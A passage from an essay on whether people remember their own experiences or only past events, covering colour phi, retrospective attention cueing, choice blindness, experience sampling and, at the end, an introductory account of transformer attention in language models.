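This reply successfully answers the argument from the red car, but it gives only limited help to the world-directed view. How the world appeared to the witness is not an event on the road, since another witness might have seen the same, unchanged car as red. A philosopher who holds that we remember only past events would do better to adopt Phillips's idea that memory preserves an earlier success. The witness never succeeded in seeing the car's red colour, so she cannot now be remembering it, and what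 she seems to remember is true only by luck.

### If the awareness makes no difference

A defender may ask why it matters whether the witness can tell her experience from the crash when she looks back. She may remember both and mistakenly think she remembers only the crash. The second premise is only that experiences can be remembered, not that people can recognise when they are remembering one.

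Chaturvedi replies that this saves the argument only by making its conclusion trivial. If what it is like to see the crash consists entirely in how the cars, the smoke and the road appear, then awareness of *seeing* the crash adds nothing to it. The defender can say that the witness has this additional awareness, but that seems to be another way of saying that she consciously sees the crash, which everyone accepts.

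So the defender can point to something that awareness of the experience contributes, but then she has to deny that the experience consists only in how the world appears. Or she can admit that there is nothing to point to, but then her opponents can accept everything in the awareness principle.

The second option may not be quite as bad as Chaturvedi suggests. A canvas makes a difference to a painting without adding a colour, and awareness might similarly be necessary for an experience without adding a separate quality. The principle would then be a substantial claim, but its defender would need an argument other than the witness's memory, since an opponent would expect that memory to have the same content.

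Defenders who take the first option have mostly appealed to feelings. Someone who remembers a job interview may also remember her nervousness, and nervousness does not appear to be a property of the interview. Chaturvedi answers that it can appear as a condition of her body, which is part of the world in the relevant sense. He says the same of pain. On one theory, a pain represents a part of the body as damaged and the damage as bad, while on another it is a command to protect that part. On both theories, the badness or urgency seems to belong to the body rather than to the experience.

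Moods are harder to deal with, because a person can be anxious or elated without being anxious or elated *about* anything. Chaturvedi replies that remembered moods would show only that people are aware of their moods, not that they are aware of an ordinary experience such as hearing a clock. He could say much the same about the reader's thought of tomorrow's lunch, which was the hardest case for the world-directed view. Kriegel's memory of thinking that he should get some coffee is therefore better evidence for the second premise than his memory of the smell, but the premise is about *every* conscious state, so it has to cover both.

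### Utpaladeva's objection

The defender's remaining option is to appeal to something in experience that people never notice when they introspect. Kriegel believes that every experience has a *subjective character*, which he also calls "for-me-ness". A blue sky and a red apple look different, but both are given *to me*. If people can remember this aspect of an experience, they can remember more than how the world appeared.

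Chaturvedi argues that they cannot, developing an objection by the tenth-century philosopher Utpaladeva, who belonged to the Hindu Śaiva tradition. Utpaladeva wanted to show that Buddhists, who reject a lasting self, cannot explain how one momentary, self-aware cognition could have another as its object. The objection has four steps:

1. To recall the subjective character of her earlier hearing, the reader needs a memory that presents it.
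2. An awareness presents something accurately by resembling it while remaining different from it. Seeing a blue cloth, for example, involves an appearance of blue, but it is not itself a cloth.
3. The memory is also a conscious state, so it has a subjective character of its own. According to Kriegel, this is exactly the same as that of the hearing.
4. So nothing distinguishes the subjective character that the memory is supposed to present from the one it has anyway.

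The reader may seem to remember that her earlier experience had a "for me" quality, but she could be noticing only the "for me" quality of her present remembering.

A defender might say that hearing a clock is given to her in a clock-like way, which differs from how a memory is given. But this difference comes from how the clock appeared, and the defender needs a difference in subjective character. She might instead say that the earlier subjective character was more in the background than the present one. Chaturvedi points out that, for Kriegel, subjective character is always in the background.

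The most natural reply is that she remembers the earlier "for me" as *past*. Chaturvedi objects that her hearing did not seem past at the time, so a memory that presents it as past is inaccurate, and the argument allows only accurate memories. But by that standard nobody could accurately remember a stroke, since the strokes did not sound past when she heard them either. A memory can present something as over without implying that it seemed over when it happened.

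His second objection to the reply is better. If the mind adds the feeling of pastness when it remembers, it may also add the feeling of recalling an earlier "for me". The reader's memory would then seem the same even if she had not been aware of her hearing.

Utpaladeva's objection is therefore stronger as a point about evidence than as a proof that such memories are impossible. A memory can be about one of two things that are exactly alike, just as the man on the train could recall one of his two thoughts about the door. If a causal chain determines which thought he recalls, it might also determine whose "for me" the reader recalls. But she could not discover this by examining the memory, and the argument was supposed to start from something people can plainly tell about their own memories.

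### What survives, and what would change minds

Chaturvedi and Silins have shown that memory does not prove the awareness principle, but as Chaturvedi acknowledges, this does not make the principle false. People may still be aware of every conscious experience they have, and Giustina and Kriegel have since proposed another argument for this, based on attention. If the reader remembers her hearing itself, and if remembering it requires that she was aware of it, then she was aware of it. Both conditions are disputed, and even if both hold, they do not show that she was aware of the experiences she has forgotten.

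A counterexample to the principle would be a conscious experience of which the person was not aware at all. Silins considers whether memory could supply one. The skateboarder Andrew Reynolds has described contests where other people heard music, but it was silent for him the whole time he skated. But when an interviewer asked whether he really blacked out, he said that "you know what you're doing". Even a clear memory of total absorption would not be enough, because he would have to remember that awareness of his experience was *absent*, and it is doubtful that memories are ever that specific.

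A more promising test is whether people can correctly recall experiences that differed from anything they could work out from the event, their bodies and their habits. Suppose someone dreaded a lunch she would normally have looked forward to, and wrote this down at the time. If people could often recall such things correctly without the note or any other clue, Silins's suggestion that they reconstruct their experiences from other materials would look much weaker. If they were accurate only when they had such clues, defenders would have less reason to think that people remember experiences as well as events.

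Success on this test is good reason to think that people retain information about their experiences. It isn't enough to show that they were aware of those experiences at the time, because an experience might leave such information behind simply by occurring. To show that they were aware, defenders need an argument that only awareness could have preserved the information.

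## Whether later events settle what was experienced

Testing whether people recall an experience correctly assumes that there was a definite experience to recall. This assumption is safe when someone recalls dreading a lunch last week. But in 1992 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that it can fail over a few hundred milliseconds, because the brain is still revising its account of what happened.

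### The spot that changes colour on the way

When a small spot flashes and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot move from the first place to the second. Psychologists call this the phi phenomenon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two spots had different colours. Kolers and von Grünau ran the experiment and published the result in 1976. When a red spot preceded a green one, people reported a spot that began to move and then turned abruptly from red to green midway. They could use a pointer to mark where it seemed to change.

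This version of the effect is called colour phi. The green spot came on 200 milliseconds after the red one, yet the change of colour seemed to happen before the spot arrived. The brain could not have determined that the spot would turn green until green light had reached the eye, so it must have arrived at the change of colour after the second flash.

Touch gives a similar result. In an experiment by Geldard and Sherrick, a machine taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. It feels like a small animal hopping up the arm in even steps, and the second tap already seems to land above the wrist. If the machine leaves out the later taps, the person feels all five taps at the wrist.

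### False memory or late experience

Dennett and Kinsbourne set out two explanations of colour phi. They call the first *Orwellian*, after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites old records. On this explanation, the person consciously sees what was shown, a still red spot and then a still green one, but a fraction of a second later her brain replaces her memory of them with a false memory of a moving spot.

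They call the second *Stalinesque*, after show trials with scripted testimony. Here the brain holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, then adds the movement and the change of colour. She sees nothing until this is done. Her experience was false and somewhat delayed, but she remembers it correctly.

Over longer periods, misremembering an experience is plainly different from having had a false one. If a surgeon could give a man a memory on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, the memory would be false, and he still would not have seen her on Sunday. But suppose that a woman without glasses jogs past him, and within about a second an old memory of someone else makes him think that she wore them. He may have seen her without glasses and immediately forgotten, or his experience may have included glasses from the start.

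Asking people to press a button as soon as they see a red spot may not decide between the explanations. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press equally fast whether or not a green spot followed, because deliberate responses are so quick that a delay of 200 milliseconds would be noticeable. This would appear to show that people saw the red spot before the green one came on. However, a defender of late experience can reply that people pressed the button because they detected the red spot *unconsciously*, and consciously saw it only afterwards.

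The two explanations therefore fit everything the person does and says. On both, the same brain events occur at the same times, and she could not tell from her own experience which explanation was true. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the contrast between them is "a difference that makes no difference". In their *Multiple Drafts* model, many processes in the brain register colour, position and movement at different times, and continually revise one another's results. Some of these results influence what the person later says and others disappear, but no single version is the true record of her experience.

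They also think the brain does not need to produce pictures of the spot on its way across. Once the brain has concluded that the spot moved, no inner observer still has to be shown the movement. They compare the brain to a British commander in Calcutta who hears of a battle before he hears of the peace treaty that preceded it. He can tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. Similarly, the brain can represent a change of colour as coming before the green flash even if it works this out afterwards. This explains well how the order can seem wrong without any effect preceding its cause, and both sides can accept it.

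If there is no fact about what the person first saw, the reflexive view faces a problem, because it holds that a conscious seeing of a still red spot includes awareness of itself, and she either had that awareness or did not. The retention view also requires a definite answer, and the false-memory explanation would count against it if true, because what she retained would differ from what she had just experienced. A later-state theorist can more easily accept that she registered a red spot and then misrepresented it when she became aware of having done so. The world-directed view is largely unaffected. Its defenders can say that two such flashes look like one moving spot regardless of when the experience occurs, much as a stick in water looks bent.

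### Why there may still be a fact

The best reply is that Dennett and Kinsbourne infer too much from the limits of report and introspection. We often date events that nobody observed by finding a sign that reliably accompanies them in clear cases. There are clear cases here too. When the flashes are further apart, people say they saw a still red spot, then a green one, and only afterwards felt that the spot must have moved. If researchers found a pattern of brain activity that occurred whenever people saw such a spot and never when they missed it, they could look for the same pattern in colour phi.

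Dennett and Kinsbourne would answer that it is arbitrary to pick one moment of processing as the start of consciousness, since no difference in function distinguishes it. But this is partly a prediction about the brain, and colour phi does not establish it. The boundary could also be vague and still have clear cases on both sides, just as childhood has no exact last day but a man of forty is clearly not a child.

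The reply seems stronger if we replace the red spot with a pain. Suppose a pinprick hurts someone for a fifth of a second and she then loses every trace of it. It is hard to believe that how we choose to describe her brain determines whether it hurt. A defender of the Multiple Drafts model can say, correctly, that we are relying on our experience of longer pains, but we would need a strong reason to stop believing that there is a fact about whether it hurt.

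In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne ask how long each scene must wait for possible revision before the person sees it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks experience occurs late, and later experiments bear on it.

### A cue after the stimulus has gone

Many theorists think that the brain settles whether we see something in the first 100 to 150 milliseconds. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) asked whether later events could still affect what we see. They showed people a single striped patch, which, unlike Sperling's twelve letters, is not too much to remember. The patch was so faint that people often missed it. When the researchers drew attention to its location after it had disappeared, people were better at detecting it and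 judging which way its stripes were tilted, and they rated it as more visible.

The late cue might make people see patches they would otherwise have missed, or it might keep a patch they had already seen from becoming less precise in memory. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They recruited twenty people and analysed the results of seventeen. Each person looked at the centre of a screen with a circle on either side, and a faint patch appeared in one circle for 50 milliseconds. Either the same circle or the other one also dimmed briefly, 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared or 100 or 400 milliseconds after.

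At least half a second later, the person rotated a clearly visible patch to match the tilt of the faint one. By then a marker showed which side the faint patch had been on, so nobody answered wrongly because they were confused about its location. People made smaller errors when the dimming had been on the same side as the faint patch. This advantage, in standard deviations, was 2.28 for the early cue, 1.21 for the cue at 100 milliseconds and 0.63 for the one at 400.

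Thibault and colleagues then separated guesses from imprecise answers. If someone has seen the patch, her errors should cluster around zero, whereas guesses should fall evenly across all angles. In their basic model, the probability of an error *x* is

p(x) = g/2π + (1 − g) f(x)

where *g* is the proportion of guesses and *f* is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, which is narrower when people remember the tilt more precisely. If the cue only preserved precision, it would narrow *f*, and if it made people see more patches, it would reduce *g*. The improvement came overwhelmingly from fewer guesses.

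This is good evidence that the cue does more than keep a seen patch sharp, but it doesn't rule out false memory in the wider sense. A person who saw the patch and then completely forgot it would also have to guess. Her visibility rating would not reveal this, because she gives it after forgetting. Still, an Orwellian would have to claim that people often lose all memory of a single patch within half a second, even though they are watching for it and have nothing else to remember. Late experience seems the more natural explanation, more clearly than in colour phi, where the second flash could explain why the brain would revise its memory of the first.

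Later studies found similar effects with other materials. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* used a sound as the late cue. *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* extended the method to speech, by playing a different stream of words to each ear while people attended to only one. A cue that came after a word had ended could still make people aware of the word they had missed. This resembles the case of the reader who notices the clock late, although the interval is shorter.

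In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues flashed printed words among visual patterns that made them hard to see. According to preLights' summary of the study (2026), each word lasted 12 to 48 milliseconds, and people heard another word about 200 milliseconds after it disappeared. If the two words were related in meaning, people were better at detecting and identifying the printed word, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals. In four further experiments, a cue before the printed word also helped people tell whether it was in capitals, while a late cue still did not.

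This would be hard to explain if the late cue restored a complete earlier experience of seeing the word. An Orwellian can answer that people saw the word in full and forgot its appearance before its meaning. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence of the earlier, fuller experience.

If these are cases of late experience, they directly challenge the retention view, because Husserl thought it was nonsense to suppose that an unconscious content could become conscious later. They would most strongly support the world-directed view, since someone who notices the patch at 400 milliseconds becomes aware of a past patch that she had not experienced earlier. They would support the later-state view less, because she discovers the patch and not her seeing of it. The reflexive view would be unaffected, because her experience could be aware of itself whenever it begins.

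Sergent (2018), in *The offline stream of conscious representations*, proposes that consciousness can be independent of the timing of the stimulus and take up information when it becomes relevant. In a later model, which Closer To Truth's *Sergent's Global Playground* describes, a broad network of brain areas can share a sensory representation for several hundred milliseconds before the person has any task that involves it. Sergent and her co-authors connect this "playground" with *covert* conscious access. If a patch can enter consciousness covertly and then fade, some of the missed patches may have been seen and forgotten. The model explains how a late cue could work but is compatible with both descriptions of what happened before the cue.

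### Perceiving as remembering

On a more radical theory, nobody perceives anything consciously until they remember it. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, suggest that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, to let animals store past events and recombine them when planning for the future. They think the brain perceives, decides and acts unconsciously, and that we consciously remember the results perhaps half a second later. We do not notice the delay because memory can place an event earlier than the act of remembering it.

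Budson and colleagues apply their theory to Exner's unnoticed clock. They argue that hearing any stroke consciously is already remembering it, so there is nothing unusual about hearing the first three strokes in retrospect. They explain colour phi in the same way, saying that the brain inserts the movement before the conscious memory forms.

They rely heavily on cases in which something later changes what people perceive. A red disc shown for 40 milliseconds looks red, but if a green disc immediately follows in the same place for the same time, people see one yellow disc. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain can alter how someone perceives a flash up to 370 milliseconds earlier. They also cite trained musicians who respond to a sound or touch within 100 to 210 milliseconds, which would be too soon if conscious perception took half a second.

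The estimate of half a second comes from Benjamin Libet, who found that he had to stimulate the surface of the brain for about that long before people felt a tingle. Dennett and Kinsbourne criticise his experiments for using very few subjects and inadequate controls. They also describe a test in which Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a pulse on the skin. The subjects took 358 milliseconds on average, and she argued that they must have felt the pulse within about 200. Libet replied that a person can begin to say "go" unconsciously. Budson and colleagues can say the same about any fast response, so fast responses cannot be used to test their theory.

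The other effects show at most that conscious perception is delayed, and something can be delayed without being a memory. For example, people who watch a football match on a delayed broadcast are not remembering the match. To show that perception is a kind of remembering, Budson and colleagues need evidence that it depends on the memory system in particular.

In *Memory and Consciousness*, a commentary on the theory, Madan argues that people can be conscious without episodic memory. Budson and colleagues can partly answer this objection because their single conscious memory system also includes sensory memory and working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use. But their claim becomes less distinctive as the system includes more kinds of memory, since few would deny that perceiving requires the brain to hold information for a fraction of a second.

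There is also evidence of memory without consciousness. Budson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Trübutschek and others in which people remembered a target's location better than chance after a delay, even when they rated the target as unseen. Budson and colleagues admit that such results are a problem for their view, but suggest that "working memory" may be the wrong name for what these people used. But if only conscious memory counts as working memory, no experiment could find unconscious working memory.

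The theory also restores the inner audience that Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected. Budson and colleagues accept that a conscious self sits in a theatre and watches memories, and deny that it needs another watcher inside it. This may avoid a regress, but it requires a point at which unconscious processing ends and conscious experience begins.

In *Blurred Lines* (2023), Hinze Hogendoorn welcomed the theory as a way to understand the odd timing of consciousness. He, Budson and Donna Rose Addis have since combined their ideas. According to Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms That Enable Conscious Experience* (2026), they hold that the brain unconsciously represents an editable timeline, which we then consciously remember, and that there is no hard boundary between perception and memory over milliseconds to seconds. The second claim is closer to Dennett and Kinsbourne's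 view than to the original theory. Without such a boundary, it may sometimes be impossible to say whether a person perceived a moving spot or misremembered two still ones.

If the original theory is right, Dignāga's premise that we can remember only what we were aware of is false, because all conscious perception would be memory of something unconscious. There would also be no conscious first phase for us to retain, as the retention view says we do. As in the later-state view, awareness comes second, but it follows an unconscious process rather than an experience. The theory fits the world-directed view better, since the reader remembers the strokes without having consciously heard them before. A defender of the reflexive view could still say that her remembering is aware of itself. None of this settles her case, because a half-second delay is much shorter than the six seconds since the first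 stroke.

### An experiment that could separate them

To distinguish late experience from false memory, researchers need a sign of conscious seeing that does not depend on what people say afterwards. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people watched a rapid series of lines, some slightly misaligned. People do not see these misalignments separately, because the brain combines them over several hundred milliseconds. A pattern of activity about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the series began correlated with the combined result. Menétrey and colleagues propose that the change to this pattern marks the shift from unconscious processing to conscious perception.

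If they are right, and the same holds for coloured spots, the green flash in colour phi would arrive well before the person saw anything. This favours the view that experience comes late. But the pattern also varied with what people reported, so it could reflect people preparing their answers. An Orwellian can say that people were briefly conscious of the separate lines and then forgot them.

A better experiment would begin with faint red spots that people sometimes see and sometimes miss. On many trials, participants would not be asked to report anything, so that researchers could look for a pattern that accompanies seeing rather than just answering. The researchers would then check for this pattern with slow pairs of red and green flashes, where everyone agrees that people first see a still red spot. Finally, they would show the green spot 200 milliseconds after the red one, and randomly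 mix these trials with others in which no green spot followed.

If the pattern for a still red spot appeared before the green flash could have any effect, yet people reported a moving spot, they would be misremembering. If the first pattern of seeing appeared later and already included the movement, they would have experienced the spot late. The same method would work for the faint patch. On trials where people ended up guessing, the pattern should appear and then vanish if they saw the patch and forgot it, but should never appear if experience comes late.

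Dennett and Kinsbourne could still ask why this pattern, rather than an earlier one, should count as the moment of seeing. Their objection would be much weaker if several independently chosen signs indicated the same moment. If signs that agreed about the slow flashes disagreed about the fast ones, that would be the best evidence yet that there is no single fact about when the person saw the spot.

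## How accurate reports of just-past experience are

Colour phi and the late cues concern fractions of a second, but people usually report what they were just thinking or feeling between a second and several minutes afterwards. These reports can go wrong in two ways. The memory may have faded, and Exner thought the trace of an unattended event fades within a few seconds. The act of reporting may also change the memory or replace it with something else. James similarly thought that saying "I feel tired" weakened the tiredness.

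If memories fade, reports should get worse with time, and people should often feel unsure of them. But if reporting replaces the memory, a person can be wrong straight away, and may still be confident and give plenty of detail.

### The wait that people leave out

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on Introspection*, asked people to do a simple task and then estimate how long they had taken. When they did one task at a time, their estimates closely tracked their real response times.

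People underestimated how long they took to respond to a second task when it overlapped with the first. People seem able to choose a response to only one signal at a time, so a second signal that follows quickly has to wait. Suppose someone normally needs 600 milliseconds to respond to a signal, but this one waits 300 milliseconds while she deals with an earlier one. She takes 900 milliseconds but estimates about 600. Corallo and colleagues found that the delay was "totally absent" from people's estimates. Later experiments have found the same error several times, though it may depend on whether a sound or a picture comes first.

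Fading does not explain this well, because people gave their estimates immediately and left out only the wait. Corallo and colleagues suggest that the estimates correspond to the time during which the brain's central resources are available for the task. A person may not consciously perceive the second signal until she has finished with the first. If so, she is wrong about the clock time but right about her experience, since she was conscious of the signal for only 600 milliseconds. If she perceived it consciously from the start, she would give the same estimate but be wrong about how long her experience lasted.

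### Explaining the wrong choice

People make a more dramatic error when they explain choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person why they had picked it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick that took about two seconds to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

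People immediately caught only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Even when Johansson and colleagues included swaps that people identified after hearing about the trick, the figure was no higher than 26%. People did no better when the two faces were clearly different. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*.

Independent raters who did not know which explanations were which found that people explained the wrong choices with as much feeling, detail and certainty as the right ones. Some people gave a reason that could only apply to the wrong face, such as the colour of her hair. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile while looking at a solemn face.

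This looks more like replacement than fading, because people gave confident, detailed answers after only a couple of seconds. But some of them may have known they had the wrong photograph and not said so.

### Noticing without saying so

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 64 people in all, designed to test this possibility. The participants made their choices on a computer, without a card trick, and the computer showed them the wrong picture on eight of thirty trials.

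In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, when they knew about the swaps and saw all the pairs again, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones. The ten people who had never objected to a swap still picked out an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. So giving reasons for a choice does not show that someone believes she made it.

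The later test is not conclusive by itself, because someone who sees a pair again might realise only then that she prefers the picture she didn't have to explain. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changed pictures before anyone told them about the swaps.

In the second experiment, which was closer to the original, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. They objected to 60% of the swaps, and could later pick out only 20 of the 68 they had let pass. Their pupils widened more after a swapped picture than after a correct one, even when they said nothing. Wider pupils can signal surprise, but they can also reflect mental effort, and the brain might register a mismatch without the person noticing it. The evidence that people notice swaps and keep quiet is therefore much weaker for faces than for colour photographs. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also acknowledges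 that its findings may not fully apply to card tricks.

People may also need a reason to trust their own memory over the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), had 77 students choose between faces on a computer. After the eighth trial, two groups saw a fake Windows error and had to go and find the experimenter, who was played by an actor. He seemed competent to one group, but told the other he lacked the skills to deal with the problem. A third group had no interruption.

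On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent experimenter clicked a button marked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had met neither. Students in all the groups rarely clicked the button when there had been no swap, so the first group was not blaming the computer indiscriminately. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

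Many students who would have accepted the wrong face still seem to have remembered enough to reject it. They might have noticed the swap but doubted themselves, or they might not have compared the face with their memory.

### Recalling the choice before seeing the face

If people have the information but do not consult it, a good interviewer might help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 30 students. Each student explained six choices, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of them. For two of the swapped choices, he asked for reasons, as before. For the third, he returned the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

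The interviewer first asked the student to imagine herself back at the moment of choosing, to hear the question again and to see the two faces as they had looked then. He then asked what happened next, in more and more detail. If a student said she had looked at the eyes, he asked whether she had also seen the rest of the face. He never asked why she had made the choice, because Petitmengin and colleagues think this question leads people to justify themselves instead of describing what they did. When the student drifted into explanations, he brought her back to the moment of choosing. She turned the photograph over only at the end.

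The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it, though the paper gives slightly different totals in different places. The 33% rate is close to the 27.5% that Johansson's group found when it repeated its experiment with 80 people in 2006. However, most of the detections came only when the experimenter asked about the experiment or revealed the trick. Students objected as soon as they saw the wrong photograph in 8 of the 25 cases with an interview and 5 of the 48 without one.

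Even so, this is strong evidence against explaining choice blindness by fading, because students who had the interview waited far longer before seeing the wrong face and still did better.

It is less clear what helped them. They recalled the chosen face before they saw the wrong one, whereas the others were looking at the wrong face while they spoke. Perhaps asking them once to describe the face before turning the card over would have worked as well. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that he never hinted at what the faces looked like, but a student who has spent half an hour answering questions about a single choice may suspect that something is wrong with it. This needs a control, given how much one clumsy experimenter changed the results in Marchant's study.

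Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of *how* they chose were reliable. Some students said they had compared the faces feature by feature, and others that they had imagined meeting the women. But a student can remember a face without remembering how she came to prefer it. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the better detection to repeated recall of the photographs and the moment of choice, and the rich descriptions to the large number of questions. If they are right, the detection rate is little evidence that the descriptions were reliable.

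Petitmengin and colleagues also treat the coherence of a description as a strong sign that it is authentic. But three of the students who failed to detect the swap had given particularly detailed and consistent descriptions. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that these students had compared their feelings about the faces and so had formed no mental picture that could help them later. This is plausible, but it relies on the students' own descriptions of how they chose, and the accuracy of those descriptions is what we need to check.

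Such descriptions are hard to assess. One student, Rodolphe, first reports having said to himself that the other woman would need something to compete with the one he preferred. When the interviewer asks how he said this, he calls it "mostly a reflex", and soon denies that he put anything into words. He may have corrected a careless first report, or the interviewer's questions may have led him to withdraw an accurate one.

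### The last moment before the beep

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to avoid some of these problems by asking about one moment at a time. In his method, known as descriptive experience sampling, a person goes about her day wearing an earphone that beeps at random times. When she hears a beep, she turns her attention to what she was experiencing at the last moment before it and makes a brief note. Within a day of collecting about six of these moments, she meets an interviewer, who asks what, if anything, she was experiencing at each one and tries to separate her descriptions from her explanations and guesses. They repeat the procedure on several days because people usually need practice.

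Suppose the reader hears a beep while thinking about tomorrow's lunch. She cannot have prepared for the beep, and she has to look back only about a second. She writes "soup, enough for two?" The next day, the interviewer asks whether she was saying this to herself, picturing the soup, or thinking about it without words or pictures. Her note records what she was thinking about, but if she didn't note whether she was using words or pictures, her answer depends on a day-old memory.

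Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel argued about the method in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), a book based on their joint interviews of a young woman they call Melanie. They agree that people's general claims about their own minds are often wrong. For example, 84% of the people who noticed none of the swaps in Johansson's choice blindness experiment thought they would have noticed such a swap. Hurlburt believes that people can do much better when they describe particular moments, with practice and an interviewer who doesn't lead them. He points out that people's samples often surprise them. Someone who is sure that she thinks in words may find hardly any words in her samples.

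Schwitzgebel is more sceptical. He thinks people can be badly wrong even about their present experience, and that in an interview they may also forget, fill gaps with theories or try to satisfy the interviewer. In his own beeper study, most of the people he asked about their visual experience, or about their experience in general, reported seeing something in every sample. People reported feelings of touch less often. But he did not think such reports could settle how much we experience outside attention, partly because someone who expects a question about her left foot may start to notice it.

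When people are surprised by what they report, this counts against one of Schwitzgebel's worries, because it suggests that they are not simply repeating what they already believed. They could still be wrong, since a new mistake can be surprising too. Hurlburt's method seems most trustworthy about the topic of a thought, which people can write down at once and often recognise easily. Schwitzgebel's doubts are more persuasive about whether a thought came in words or pictures, especially if the person did not consider this until the interview. Nobody has an independent record of Melanie's experience to compare with her reports.

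### Causes, contents and access

Experiments like these do not prove that we cannot introspect, though many people cite them as proof. Being wrong about why one did something is different from being wrong about what one experienced, and neither error implies that one has no access to the past experience.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case that people can be wrong about the causes of their responses. They reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced their response, or aware of the stimulus but not its influence. They concluded that we may have little or no direct introspective access to higher mental processes. Choice blindness strongly supports the claim about causes, because a person who says he picked a woman for her dark hair, when the woman he picked was blonde, is not giving the reason for his choice.

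Someone could remember her experience perfectly and still be wrong about its causes. If the smell of onions made her think of soup, she might remember both the smell and the thought without knowing that the smell caused the thought. To know that, she would need to know whether she would have thought of soup without the smell, and she can't learn this from her memory of a single evening.

Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people also make up their reasons when there has been no swap. They base this on how similar the explanations are in the two cases. The similarity justifies some suspicion but not much more, since people can sound equally sure whether they are right or mistaken.

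Choice blindness also provides some evidence that people misreport contents, because those who really missed a swap were wrong about which face they had preferred. But they may have been mistaken about the face rather than about the experience of choosing it. People are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces, and someone might correctly remember a slight preference, or a feeling of indifference, but attach it to the wrong photograph. In the study by Corallo and colleagues, leaving out the wait is an error about content only if people were conscious of the second signal during it. To demonstrate such errors directly, researchers would need to know what a person experienced without relying on what she later said.

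None of the studies shows that people have no access to the past state. The remarks about a smile that was no longer there, the objections to an incompetent experimenter and the success of guided recall suggest that people keep information about a choice even when they fail to use it. The accurate estimates of time in a single task are also evidence of some access. But people may recover only the face they saw or the length of the task, as the world-directed view holds, and not the seeing or the choosing.

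### What the rival views should expect

Because the later-state view separates an experience from the knowledge of it, it predicts that people will sometimes be wrong about their own experiences, like Armstrong's patient in the dentist's chair. But it doesn't predict how often they will be wrong. It would be equally consistent with people catching 13% or 80% of the swaps, so the errors give it little support.

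These results do not seriously undermine the reflexive view either. Brentano expected memory to make mistakes, and someone could have been aware of choosing the first face but forgotten it by the time she explained her choice. The results do weaken Sartre's main evidence, his ready answer that he was counting cigarettes. Johansson's participants also readily explained what they had done, and some of their explanations were wrong. So even if Sartre was right about the cigarettes, a quick and confident answer is not enough to show that a person was aware of her experience at the time.

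The retention view faces a more serious objection. If a person still retains the face she chose when she is shown the wrong one, we might expect her to notice the difference. Husserl could reply that retaining something does not require attending to it, and that she was attending to the photograph in her hand. The success of guided recall seems to fit this reply, but after 17 minutes or more she is presumably recollecting the face, so her success is not evidence that she retained it throughout.

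Husserl would find it harder to explain why people leave out the wait when they estimate their time on the second task. If they are conscious of the second signal during the wait, they should still retain that experience when they make the estimate a moment later. He could say that they retain it but do not count it as time spent on the task. Otherwise, the signal was unconscious during the wait and became conscious only afterwards, which he thought impossible.

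## What a language model keeps of its own earlier states

Unlike a person's experience, a language model's processing can be recorded in full, so researchers can work out exactly what remains of an earlier state when the model reports on it. A model's "state" here means only the numbers it computes at some point. It has "access" to an earlier state if information about that state affects what it writes later. A system could have such access without being conscious of anything.

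### How a model produces text

Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers and uses a list of 2,560 numbers for each token.

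In each layer, an operation called *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three further lists for each token, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, and uses the results to weight the values:

w(t, j) = softmax over j of (q_t · k_j / √d)

output(t) = sum over j of w(t, j) v_j

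Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The keys determine how much each earlier token's value contributes. Each layer does this several times in parallel, then processes each token's list separately.

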